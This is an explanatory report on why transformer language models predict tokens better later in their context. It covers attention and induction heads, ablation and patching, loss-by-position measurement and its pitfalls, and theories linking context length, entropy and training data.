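# How Transformers Predict Better Later in Their Context, and the Circuits Behind It

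## What a transformer computes and what in-context learning means

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and gives a probability to every word or part of a word that could come next. Nearly all large language models are transformers, the design that Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call the standard architecture for such models. A transformer usually predicts the later parts of a text better than the opening, and a short passage gives an idea of why:

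> The village's new vet was Dr Ismene Farrow. She had moved down from Leeds in March with two greyhounds and a van full of books. On Monday our cat refused to eat, so I telephoned Dr Ismene

The next word is very probably "Farrow". When "Ismene" first appeared, thousands of surnames could have followed it, and nothing favored "Farrow". The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are the same at both points, so the later prediction must become easier through something that happens while the model processes the text. Some part of the network has to carry the surname from the first sentence to the end of the third. Which parts do this, and how much of the general improvement over a long text do they account for?

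The same effect appears in real text, though it can also make some predictions worse. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues compared a model's predictions for the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* before and after a brief period early in training. Most of the changes were in predictions of words that the paragraph repeats. The model became far better at predicting the last piece of "The Dursleys". It became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because both earlier uses of "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley". Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that one paragraph is only an anecdote, but it suggests that a model that relies on its context will predict less accurately when a text breaks its own pattern.

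### Tokens, context and loss

A token is the unit of text that a model reads and predicts, either a word or part of a word. Words can be split into tokens in ways that look arbitrary. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "Ralph", which is one token when it follows a space and two tokens, "R" and "alph", when it doesn't.

The context of a prediction is the earlier tokens that the model can use, so the 500th token of a text has at most 499 tokens of context. Models also have a maximum context length. It was 1,024 tokens for most of the models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) and 2,048 for GPT-3, which OpenAI described later that year.

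At each position the model computes one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary (50,257 of them in Kaplan and colleagues' models). The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The results are positive and add up to 1, so raising one logit on its own lowers the probability of every other token.

The loss at position $t$ is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that did come next:

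$$L_t = -\ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The loss is measured in nats, and lower is better. If the model gives "Farrow" a probability of 0.01, the loss is $-\ln 0.01 \approx 4.61$ nats. Reducing the loss by one nat multiplies the probability by $e$, or about 2.72.

The loss on a single token tells us little, since some words would surprise any reader, so researchers average over many texts. Kaplan and colleagues' main figure also averages over all positions in the context, which hides differences between early and late tokens. Measuring improvement with position requires separate averages for different positions. For example, the token-loss difference is the average loss at token 50 minus the average loss at token 500.

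### How information moves through the network

A transformer begins by converting each token into a vector, its embedding. From then on every position has its own running vector, the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to. In GPT-3 this vector has 12,288 numbers, and 96 layers add to it in turn. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write one layer as two additions:

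$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

$$h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

$h_{\ell-1}$ is the residual stream that enters layer $\ell$, $\mathrm{Attn}_\ell$ is the combined output of the layer's attention heads, and $\mathrm{MLP}_\ell$ is the output of its multi-layer perceptron (MLP). The equations leave out a rescaling step called layer normalisation. Because each layer adds its outputs to the residual stream, the final vector is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the attention heads and MLPs. A last linear map converts that sum into logits.

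Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, but what one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. A head in layer 20 can therefore use what a head in layer 3 added. Because the stream is a sum with a separate term for each component, researchers can also study one component at a time.

An attention head moves information from earlier positions to the current one. From the residual stream at each position $s$ it computes, with weight matrices of its own, three much shorter vectors: a query $q_s$, a key $k_s$ and a value $v_s$. The query at the current position $t$ stands for what the head is matching on there, the key for what position $s$ offers to be matched, and the value for what the head will copy from $s$ if the match is good. The dot product of query and key gives a score, and a softmax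 over positions turns the scores into attention weights:

$$A_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{r \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_r / \sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. With three positions and scaled scores of 2, 0 and 0, the best match receives about 79 percent of the weight and the other two share the rest. The head then takes the average of the value vectors under these weights, multiplies it by an output matrix $W_O$, and adds the result to the residual stream at position $t$:

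$$\Delta h_t = W_O \sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\, v_s$$

A head's queries and keys determine where it takes information from, while its values and output matrix determine what it takes and how that enters the residual stream at the destination. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two operations are separable, and researchers often study them one at a time.

The sums run only over positions up to $t$ because the model uses causal masking. It sets the score of every later position to minus infinity before the softmax, which gives those positions zero weight. Training needs the mask because the model learns from all positions of a text in the same pass, and without it a head at position $t$ could copy the token that the model has to predict. With the mask, each prediction can depend only on the tokens up to that point, so the number of positions the model can draw on grows by one with each token.

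An MLP layer does something quite different. It takes the vector at one position, expands it into a larger set of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$ to each, and maps the result back to the original size:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h_t) = W_2\, \sigma(W_1 h_t + b_1) + b_2$$

In the original transformer of *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the feed-forward layer expands a vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, then reduces it back to 512. It does this to "each position separately and identically".

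Only attention moves information between positions, so a transformer has to go through its attention heads to use earlier words in a prediction. Elhage and colleagues consider the extreme case of a transformer with no layers, which converts a token into a vector and the vector straight into logits. Such a model can at best learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". With MLP layers but no attention, it could compute a more elaborate function of the current token, and of its position number if the embedding includes one, but it would still have no access to the vet's surname when it reached the second "Ismene".

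MLP layers can still contribute to that gain. Once a head has brought in information about "Farrow", the MLP layers at that position can combine it with what is already there and change the prediction. The embedding of "Farrow" contains no information about the word before it, though, so a head matching on "Ismene" can't use that embedding to find the surname. Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote the token that followed it, solve this problem with the help of a head in an earlier layer.

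### Two meanings of in-context learning

In-context learning means that a model predicts better by using information in its context, with no change to its weights. Researchers have used the phrase for two different measurements, which Olsson and colleagues trace to two papers from 2020.

Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls at later positions, where the model has more context. This drop can be measured on any text without choosing a task, and it includes the benefit of a repeated name, a settled topic or a consistent style. Olsson and colleagues chose this measure because it is general, though they acknowledged that it doesn't isolate any particular behaviour.

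*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, used "in-context learning" to mean learning a task from examples. Brown and colleagues put worked examples in the prompt, typically 10 to 100, added a new query, and checked the answer. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 64.3 percent with an instruction alone, 68.0 percent with one example and 71.2 percent with several. They left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one from its training, and intended their terms to cover both. This usage remains common. *When Context Sticks* (2026), for example, defines in-context learning as learning tasks from a few demonstrations.

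The two measurements need not agree. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, compared an ordinary 36-layer transformer with a looped one, which runs a block of its layers twice in each pass and so has fewer weights. The looped model's loss fell further between early and late tokens but was still higher than the ordinary model's at the end of the sequence. Despite its higher late-token loss, the looped model solved more of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K benchmark at every number of examples tested, though the ordinary model had almost caught up at eight examples. Kapl and colleagues call the measurements related but distinct and say that different mechanisms may underlie them.

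This report is about how loss falls at later tokens. It discusses few-shot accuracy (the share of new queries a model answers correctly after a few examples) only where the same circuits are involved.

### Circuits, ablation and patching

A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them that together carry out an identifiable computation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a hypothetical example in which an attention head and a neuron are both needed to complete "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". The attention head, in the first layer, copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". The neuron, in the next MLP layer, responds to the combination of "Nobel" and "Peace" by raising the logit of "Prize".

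A diagram like this is a hypothesis until someone tests it by changing the network's internals and measuring the effect on its output. Ablation is the blunter way to do this. The experimenter removes a component's contribution, by setting it to zero or replacing it with its average over many texts, and measures what gets worse. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning inside a network. If ablating a head raises the loss at late tokens, the rest of the network depended on that head for those texts.

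Ablation does not reveal what the head contributed. If removing a component spoils the completion of "The Colosseum is in", the component may have processed the landmark, but it may just as well have registered that the sentence is in English or concerns a location. Ablation can also exaggerate a component's importance, because the replacement may produce a combination of activations that later layers never received in training.

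Finding no damage is even weaker evidence, because some networks contain backup heads, which do little until another head fails and then take over part of its work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which this compensation made up for about 70 percent of the lost effect, so the remaining damage would greatly understate the head's contribution.

Patching is more selective. The experimenter runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", and copies an activation from one run into the other. If an activation from the Louvre prompt changes the answer from Rome to Paris, it carried information about the landmark. Both prompts are in English and about a location, so those properties cannot explain the change.

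The direction of the transplant determines what it tests. Inserting an activation from a run on an intact prompt into a run on a corrupted one tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Inserting the corrupted activation into the intact run tests whether the behaviour needs the original. In the Nobel circuit, the neuron needs both the head's output and the word "Peace". If random words replace the prompt, restoring the head's output alone doesn't restore the prediction, because "Peace" is still missing. Corrupting the head's output in the intact run does break the prediction. When either of two heads could do a job alone, restoring one is enough to repair the behaviour, and corrupting only one leaves it unharmed.

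Restoring the neuron's output is sufficient to bring back "Prize", but only because that output was recorded in the intact run and already contains the result of the head's computation. The test therefore shows that the information passes through the neuron, and a good deal of the computation may happen upstream.

Patching also misses components that do the same thing for both prompts. For example, changing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" to "Joe Biden is the leader of" reveals components that distinguish the two politicians, but not those that establish in both cases that the answer should be a country. A result applies to the kind of prompts tested, and the model may use other components on other text.

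Ablation and patching can give opposite results for the same component. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that, in an idealised model, patching any single component can flip a decision even when ablating any single component does not. In its example, the decision has a margin of 1 and each ablation shifts it by only ½, so an experimenter who ran only the ablations would call every one of these components dispensable. A patch replaces the component's contribution with the one from the opposing prompt, which can push the decision past the margin.

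Testing a whole circuit at once avoids some of these problems. The experimenter corrupts everything outside the proposed circuit to check whether the behaviour survives, then removes the circuit to check whether the behaviour disappears. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at the same time, partly because networks often have redundant routes to the same prediction.

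## How prediction improves with position, and how it is measured

### The loss-by-position curve

Over $M$ texts, a model's average loss at position $t$ is

$$L(t) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} -\ln p\left(x^{(j)}_t \mid x^{(j)}_1, \dots, x^{(j)}_{t-1}\right)$$

where $x^{(j)}_t$ is token $t$ of text $j$. A plot of $L(t)$ against $t$ is the loss-by-position curve. On ordinary text it falls steeply over the opening tokens and ever more gently after that.

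In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues reported that, for a model of fixed size, the curve over 1,024 tokens follows a power law. Later that year Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, described the curve for language as a power law plus a constant:

$$L(t) \approx L_\infty + \left(\frac{t_0}{t}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $L_\infty$ is the level the curve approaches, while $t_0$ and $\alpha$ set how fast it gets there. Each doubling of the position shrinks the part of the loss above $L_\infty$ by the same proportion. Going from token 500 to token 1,000 therefore shrinks it by the same fraction as going from token 50 to token 100, but takes ten times as many tokens.

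Kaplan and colleagues weren't sure whether the power law reflected long-range correlations in language or was something that transformers and their training produce on any data. The results of Henighan and colleagues favour the first explanation. They trained nearly identical transformers on video clips and on images. The average loss per video frame followed a power law plus a constant, as it does for language. For images, which the model predicted pixel by pixel, the loss did not follow this pattern and was highest for the first pixels and near the centre of the picture. Since similar networks produced such different curves, the shape must depend on the data. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) builds on the hypothesis that uncertainty about the next token itself falls as a power law of context length.

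### The token-loss difference

A whole curve is hard to track through training or compare across dozens of models, so Olsson and colleagues reduced it to the token-loss difference, $L(50) - L(500)$. They call the two positions somewhat arbitrary. Fifty tokens are usually enough for a model to identify the language and type of document, and token 500 is near the end of a 512-token context. In their models, the difference was below 0.15 nats early in training, then rose abruptly to about 0.4 nats and stayed there for the rest of training.

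What does 0.4 nats amount to? Let $G(t) = e^{-L(t)}$, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct tokens at position $t$. Then

$$\frac{G(500)}{G(50)} = e^{L(50)-L(500)} = e^{0.4} \approx 1.49$$

The typical probability of the correct token is about 49 percent higher at token 500 than at token 50. For example, a probability of 5 percent at token 50 would rise to about 7.5 percent at token 500. Before the transition, the increase was at most about 16 percent ($e^{0.15} \approx 1.16$).

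A token-loss difference of 0.4 nats is an average that can arise in different ways. Every token might become 0.4 nats easier to predict, or nine tokens in ten might stay as hard as before while the tenth becomes 4 nats easier, which multiplies its probability by about 55.

### Why small and large models scored alike

Olsson and colleagues found that, after the transition, the token-loss difference was nearly the same for a two-layer model as for a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. This is surprising because one would expect a large model to make better use of its context. They also measured the drop in loss from various earlier positions to the last token of an 8,192-token context, and the models still differed only slightly, so the choice of positions doesn't explain the result.

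The large models predicted better at every position, but they gained most of their advantage over the small models within the first ten tokens. The difference in loss between two later positions leaves out any advantage a model already has at the earlier one. In a made-up example, a small model's loss is 4.0 nats at token 50 and 3.6 at token 500, while a large model's is 3.0 and 2.6. Both have a token-loss difference of 0.4 nats, although the large model gives the correct token about 2.7 times as much probability at both positions.

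Olsson and colleagues suggest that the advantage of large models comes so early because they have learned more about the world in training and so need less from the context. A model that can recognise a recipe from its first five words has less left to learn from the next forty. Around token 100, the small models gained slightly more per token than the large ones, probably because they were picking up easy information that the large models had already used. Kaplan and colleagues had also found, in a different set of models, that larger ones improved more quickly at early tokens. An equal drop in loss may still be a greater achievement for a large model, since it is presumably harder to remove another 0.4 nats from a loss that is already low.

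Later measurements cast doubt on whether the constant is a general property of transformers. In 2026 Kapl and colleagues computed the same difference for models of up to 3 billion parameters, averaging over positions 40–60 and 490–510 to reduce noise. In their runs the difference declined during training because predictions of early tokens improved more than predictions of later ones. It also varied between models of similar depth that reused their layers differently. These experiments don't settle whether size alone matters, because the 3-billion-parameter models also had a different tokenizer, different training data and a longer context than the smaller ones.

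### Which words need a long context

The loss-by-position curve compares different tokens at different positions. Cífka and Liutkus (2022), in *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing*, instead kept the token fixed and varied how much of the preceding text the model received. For each token they computed

$$p(x_{n+1} \mid x_{n-c+1}, \dots, x_n)$$

for every context length $c$ from 1 to 1,023. This is a fair test for the models they used, because those models had trained on chunks of text that could begin anywhere in a document. A chunk that starts in mid-sentence was nothing unusual for them.

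Cífka and Liutkus give an example from a *Harry Potter* book. An owl swoops through a dining-room window, a guest runs screaming from the house, and her husband explains that she is "mortally afraid of birds". The last few words alone leave many possible fears, but "birds" becomes much easier to predict once the context reaches back to the owl. They found that such large changes are sparse, especially at long context lengths, and can often be traced to a particular informative word.

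Across all the words in their documents, most of the improvement came between 8 and 256 tokens of context. For GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, the loss on most parts of speech levelled off at 16 to 64 tokens. Proper nouns, such as the vet's surname in the opening example, were the hardest category to predict from a short context, but their loss kept falling as the context grew. They became easier to predict than common nouns at 162 tokens, and their loss continued to fall beyond that.

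Cífka and Liutkus also found that distant text mattered relatively less for the larger models than for the smallest, which fits the observation that large models extract more from the first few tokens. They tested only three models on eight English documents totaling about 20,000 tokens.

Newer work on much longer documents also finds that distant text helps a small minority of tokens. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on a collection of government reports, comparing each token's loss given the full preceding text with its loss given only the nearest 4,096 tokens. It defined a "long key token" as one whose loss was below 2 nats with the full text and more than 2 nats higher without the distant text, which means that removing the distant text cut the token's probability by a factor of more than seven. Only 1.42 percent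 of tokens met this definition. Another 25.20 percent were easy to predict with the full text but even easier without the distant text.

These proportions help explain why average loss flattens. If distant text lowers the loss by 2 nats on 1.42 percent of tokens and has no effect on the rest, the average falls by only 0.028 nats. The curve can therefore look almost flat even where distant text still greatly improves the prediction of a few tokens.

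### What can distort the measurement

Only long documents have a 5,000th token. If researchers average over whatever text is available at each position, the early positions mix forum posts, news items and books, while the late positions come mostly from books and reports. The loss could then fall because books are easier to predict than forum posts. Kapl and colleagues avoided this by selecting 10,000 web documents that were each long enough to fill the model's whole context, so the average at every position covers the same documents. Their curve therefore describes only long documents.

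Some parts of a document can also be harder to predict than others. The opening of an article introduces its subject and main characters, while the end may be a standard copyright notice. The loss would then be lower at the end than at the opening, even for a model that used only the previous ten words.

One remedy is to randomise where each text starts. *Forgetting Transformer* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2025) used LongCrawl64, a dataset of long web texts prepared by "rolling" each sequence, which moves a random number of tokens from the end to the beginning. The copyright notice is then equally likely to appear at any position. Rolling joins each sequence's original end to its original beginning, but on average all positions are equally hard to predict given the same amount of context.

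After rolling, the slope of the curve at position $t$ reflects how much the model gains from text about $t$ tokens back. For example, the 90th token has 89 tokens before it. If a model could use only the nearest 89 tokens to predict the 100th, the two tokens would be about equally hard to predict on average. So if $L(100)$ is lower than $L(90)$, the ten tokens furthest back must have helped. Lin and colleagues note that positions may be fairly even in difficulty without rolling, but rolling removes the need to assume this.

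Poor early prediction inflates the token-loss difference, and rolling does not correct for this. Olsson and colleagues found the problem when they ablated attention heads in small models. Removing most of the heads that were not induction heads increased the difference, as if the ablation had improved the models' in-context learning. Their explanation is that a model can predict some tokens either from general knowledge of language or from the context. When ablation impairs its use of general knowledge, the model depends on context for more tokens, and it has more context late in a text.

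For the same reason, a better model can have a smaller difference between early and late loss. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) describes a method that, unlike in-context learning, keeps adjusting some of a model's weights as it reads. In tests with contexts of 32,000 tokens, its loss was lower than an ordinary transformer's at every position, but only slightly lower near the end. The ordinary transformer improved more between early and late tokens only because its loss on early tokens was higher. The paper's informal explanation is that fixed weights have to serve all future positions at once. Similarly, Kaplan and colleagues had found earlier that even fairly small models trained on contexts of only 8 tokens could beat their largest 1,024-token models on very early tokens. Training for long contexts may therefore reduce accuracy at the start of a text, which would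 increase the measured improvement.

The simplest precaution is to report the early and late losses as well as the difference between them, as Kapl and colleagues do.

### Contexts of many thousands of tokens

Current models accept contexts far longer than 500 tokens, and the curve is harder to interpret at those lengths. If it is flat between tokens 10,000 and 20,000, the more distant text may contain nothing more that helps prediction, or the model may be failing to use it.

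The conditional entropy of a text is an ideal predictor's average uncertainty about the next token, given the context. Extra context can't increase it, since an ideal predictor could always ignore the addition, and *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* treats it as never rising with context length. So if the loss rises with more context, on text of equal difficulty, the model is the cause. A falling loss is evidence that the distant text contains useful information, but a flat loss could mean either that the distant text adds none or that the model fails to use it.

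Falling losses have shown that earlier text helps prediction over longer distances than people once thought. In the mid-twentieth century Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess the next letter of English texts, and he took the results to suggest that uncertainty levels off after about 100 characters of context. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, 2025) used language models instead of people and found that in many cases uncertainty keeps falling to at least 10,000 characters, or roughly 2,500 tokens.

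Many papers on longer contexts report perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average loss. Lin and colleagues warn against judging the use of context from perplexity over all positions up to a given length. Suppose the loss is 4 nats for each of the first 1,000 tokens and 3 nats for every token after that, so the loss-by-position curve is flat from token 1,001 onwards. The average loss over the whole context still falls from 3.5 nats at 2,000 tokens to 3.1 nats at 10,000, and perplexity falls from 33 to 22, because the first 1,000 tokens make up a smaller share of the longer context.

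*Positional Encoding via Token-Aware Phase Attention* (2025) compared several position encodings, which let a transformer's attention take account of the order and distance of tokens. It measured perplexity on PG19, a collection of books, with sliding windows of different lengths. With every encoding, perplexity fell from about 13.0 for windows of 1,000 tokens to about 11.8 for windows of 16,000, an improvement of $\ln(13.0/11.8) \approx 0.10$ nats from sixteen times as much context. Olsson and colleagues had measured an improvement of 0.4 nats between positions only ten times apart, though with different models and text.

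With still longer windows, perplexity rose sharply for the common rotary encoding and eventually for YaRN, a method of extending it, but it stayed low up to 64,000 tokens with the encoding the paper proposes. Each encoding was tested on the same books, so the books can't explain the rise. Lin and colleagues likewise found that prediction past the training length depends on how a model was trained. In one of their models, the curve beyond that length changed with the learning rate and the amount of training data, and more data often made it worse.

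Loss can also rise as the *training* context gets longer, which is a separate matter. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) compared models trained with different context windows and found that loss fell as the window grew to an intermediate length, then rose. Each window length corresponds to a different model, so the result doesn't mean that later tokens in a text are harder to predict than earlier ones. The paper hypothesizes that a model with plenty of relevant information in its context has less need to store that information in its weights. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs*, also argue that there is an optimal context length, which in their theory depends on training set size.

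Testing another kind of model on the same text can show why a loss curve flattens. Lin and colleagues trained transformers and recurrent models, all with about 760 million parameters, on sequences of 16,384 tokens. A recurrent model compresses everything it has read into a state of fixed size, whereas a transformer's attention heads can look back at each earlier position. The transformers' loss kept falling up to 16,384 tokens, while the recurrent models' curves began to flatten at about 5,000 tokens and were level after 10,000. The text therefore still contained useful information that the recurrent models were failing to use.

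A second test supports this reading. The researchers hid a sentence in a long irrelevant text and asked a question that only this sentence could answer. The recurrent models did poorly even within their training length. The transformers answered perfectly when the hidden sentence contained both the question and the answer, but sometimes failed when it contained only the answer.

Such comparisons can't prove that a text contains no more useful information, because a better model might still find some. *Which State Should Prediction Read?* (2026) continued training its transformers on contexts of 32,000 tokens, and beyond token 4,000 their loss was flat or falling on both books and long web documents. Where it was flat, the text may have contained little more useful information, or these models may have missed it. The study found that a lower loss at late positions doesn't guarantee better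 use of distant text. One modified design had a loss 0.043 to 0.044 nats lower than the ordinary transformer's on the books at all positions beyond token 4,000, but it was worse at retrieving a passkey hidden in the text at context lengths of 16,000 and 32,000 tokens.

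## Why earlier text carries information about later text

### The lowest loss that a context allows

A model's loss depends partly on the text and partly on the model. To separate the two, imagine a predictor that knows the true probability $P$ of every possible continuation. Its average loss after $n$ tokens is the conditional entropy

$$H_n = \mathbb{E}\left[-\ln P(x_{n+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_n)\right]$$

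No predictor can have a lower average loss from the same $n$ tokens. A real model gives probabilities $Q$ that differ from $P$, and its average loss is

$$L(n+1) = H_n + D_n, \qquad D_n = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{P(x_{n+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_n)}{Q(x_{n+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_n)}\right]$$

$D_n$ is zero if the model's probabilities are exactly right and positive otherwise.

$H_n$ cannot rise with $n$ if the text is stationary, meaning that a given passage is equally probable at every position. An ideal predictor can ignore extra context, so on average it predicts the 11th token at least as well from all ten earlier tokens as from the nearest nine. Because the text is stationary, predicting the 11th token from the nearest nine is exactly as hard as predicting the 10th from the nine before it. Therefore $H_{10} \le H_9$, and the same argument works for every $n$. Whole documents aren't stationary,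 but passages cut from a corpus at random points come close.

Earlier text makes later text easier to predict on average, but not in every case. "Time" nearly always follows "Once upon a", but a reader who learns that the text is a collection of parodies has reason to be less sure.

A real model's loss can rise with context if $D_n$ grows by more than $H_n$ falls. Shi and colleagues argue that $D_n$ tends to grow because the ideal predictor becomes a more complicated function of its input, which makes it harder to approximate from limited training data. They trained small GPT-2-style models with various context lengths on 200 to 750 million tokens of web text. For each amount of data, the loss was lowest at an intermediate context length, and this length increased with the amount of data. Accuracy also rose and then fell when they gave an already trained model more of a text before it answered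 a question.

### Hilberg's hypothesis

In 1990 the German engineer Wolfgang Hilberg replotted the results of Shannon's letter-guessing experiments on logarithmic axes. About a dozen points lay roughly on a straight line, according to *Excess entropy in natural language* (Dębowski, 2011). Hilberg conjectured that the total entropy of a passage of $n$ characters grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, so that $H_n$ falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, and that this continues far beyond the 100 or so characters Shannon had studied.

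The total entropy is the sum of the conditional entropies of the individual characters. If this sum grows like $\sqrt{n}$, each further character adds an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so $H_n$ falls towards zero. A long enough context would then leave no doubt about the next character. Dębowski considers this unrealistic, though he doesn't rule it out. A weaker version of the hypothesis allows for some uncertainty that never goes away:

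$$H_n - H_\infty \propto n^{-\gamma}$$

Here $H_\infty$ is the uncertainty that remains however long the context is, and $\gamma$ sets how quickly the rest disappears. Hilberg's original conjecture corresponds to $\gamma = 1/2$ and $H_\infty = 0$. Henighan and colleagues fitted the same kind of formula, a power law plus a constant, to their models' losses, but this one describes the text itself.

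Nobody knows whether $H_\infty$ is zero for English. The long decline in uncertainty that Scheibner and colleagues measured on web text was much slower than the data at shorter lengths would have suggested, and poetry seemed to reach a plateau. About half of the decline on web text came from a growing minority of tokens that became almost certain, and the other half from slightly better predictions of the remaining tokens. Scheibner and colleagues also looked for long-range structure without a language model, by counting how often pairs of characters occur at a given distance. They found that characters thousands of positions apart still carry a very small amount of information about each other.

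### How training data limits the usable context

Distant text improves a model's predictions only if the model has learned to use it. In *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues calculate how far back a model can learn to use text when trained on a given amount of data.

They first estimated $\gamma$ by training transformers from scratch on larger and larger portions of two datasets, TinyStories (short stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) and WikiText (Wikipedia articles). Counting how often each token follows each context doesn't work, because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with $n$. But each model's average loss is an upper bound on $H_n$. With more training data, the losses for small $n$ settled on a stable curve, and a power law fitted to the start of that curve gave $\gamma = 0.325$ for TinyStories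 and $0.265$ for WikiText. At these rates, doubling the context removes about 20 percent of the uncertainty above $H_\infty$ for TinyStories and about 17 percent for WikiText.

Several types of network produced consistent curves, which suggests that $\gamma$ is a property of the text. The WikiText value is less certain because it comes from only the first three points on the curve. The losses further along had not yet settled.

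Next they measured how quickly correlations between tokens weaken with distance. For every pair of tokens, they compared how often the two occur $n$ positions apart with how often this would happen by chance. The strongest pattern in the resulting table (its largest singular value) shrinks roughly as $n^{-\beta}$, with $\beta = 0.88$ for TinyStories and $0.94$ for WikiText. A sample of $P$ training tokens also contains accidental correlations, with a typical size of about $1/\sqrt{P}$. A model can detect the real pattern only where it is stronger than this noise:

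$$n^{-\beta} \gtrsim P^{-1/2} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \lesssim n^*(P) \propto P^{1/(2\beta)}$$

The distance $n^*(P)$ is the model's usable horizon. For TinyStories, ten times as much training data extends it by a factor of about 3.7.

If the model predicts well from everything within its horizon and gains nothing from text beyond it, its loss is roughly the conditional entropy at $n^*(P)$. Putting the horizon into Hilberg's formula then gives the average loss of a model trained on $P$ tokens:

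$$\bar{L}(P) - H_\infty \propto P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

The predicted exponents are 0.185 for TinyStories (0.172 to 0.198 given the uncertainty in $\gamma$ and $\beta$) and 0.141 for WikiText (0.116 to 0.166). Cagnetta and colleagues also fitted exponents directly to the losses of their trained models. Using the five smallest training sets, they obtained 0.177 to 0.195 for TinyStories and 0.132 to 0.155 for WikiText. These are close to the predictions, even though no parameters in the theory were adjusted to fit the losses. The match was looser with twelve training sets, where the TinyStories exponent fell to between 0.149 and 0.175. They expect the formula to fail once the horizon approaches the model's maximum context length.

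The calculation assumes that the model quickly learns to use tokens within the horizon. If the error in using nearby tokens shrank only as $P^{-\delta}$, with $\delta$ smaller than $\gamma/(2\beta)$, that error would dominate and the loss would follow the slower exponent $\delta$. Cagnetta and colleagues found that the error shrank fast enough for contexts of up to 12 tokens, but they expect it to shrink too slowly in shallow networks.

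The usable horizon in these experiments was only a few tens of tokens, even with the most training data. The results therefore support the theory over a few sentences, but they don't show that the same exponents describe the improvement between tokens 50 and 500.

### Prediction as Bayesian updating

Conditional entropy measures how much earlier text helps, but not what the text contributes. One possibility is that the opening of a document reveals properties that the rest of it shares, such as its language, topic and format. In 2021 Xie and colleagues built a theory of in-context learning on this idea, which a post by the Stanford AI Lab explains. They treat each document as the product of a hidden "concept" $\theta$, which the model has to infer from the text. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of each concept after $n$ tokens is

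$$p(\theta \mid x_{1:n}) \propto p(\theta)\, p(x_{1:n} \mid \theta)$$

where $x_{1:n}$ stands for the first $n$ tokens and $p(\theta)$, the prior, is how common the concept was in training. The prediction is an average over concepts, weighted by these probabilities:

$$p(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n}) = \sum_\theta p(\theta \mid x_{1:n})\, p(x_{n+1} \mid \theta, x_{1:n})$$

A small example shows how this lowers the loss. Suppose a text contains only the tokens x and y and comes from one of two equally likely sources. Source A produces x with probability 0.8 at every position, and source B produces it with probability 0.2. Before seeing any tokens, the predictor gives x a probability of $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.5$, so the expected loss on the first token is $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ nats.

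If the first token is x, source A was four times as likely to produce it, and the probability of A rises to 0.8. The next token is then x with probability $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$. If the first token is y, the same reasoning gives y a probability of 0.68. Either way, the expected loss on the second token is

$$-0.68 \ln 0.68 - 0.32 \ln 0.32 \approx 0.627$$

The first two tokens match with probability 0.68. In that case the third matches them with probability 0.765, and its expected loss is 0.546 nats. The first two differ with probability 0.32, in which case the evidence cancels out and the expected loss returns to 0.693. The average for the third token is 0.593. As the text goes on, the predictor becomes almost certain of the source, and the expected loss tends to 0.500, the loss due to the source's own randomness. The predictor uses the same rule throughout, so its expected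 loss falls only because it has more evidence.

This hidden choice raises the expected loss above 0.500 by a total of only $\ln 2$, or 0.693 nats, over every position in an endless text. Most of this excess occurs in the first few tokens, so a single two-way property can't produce a decline that continues for thousands of tokens.

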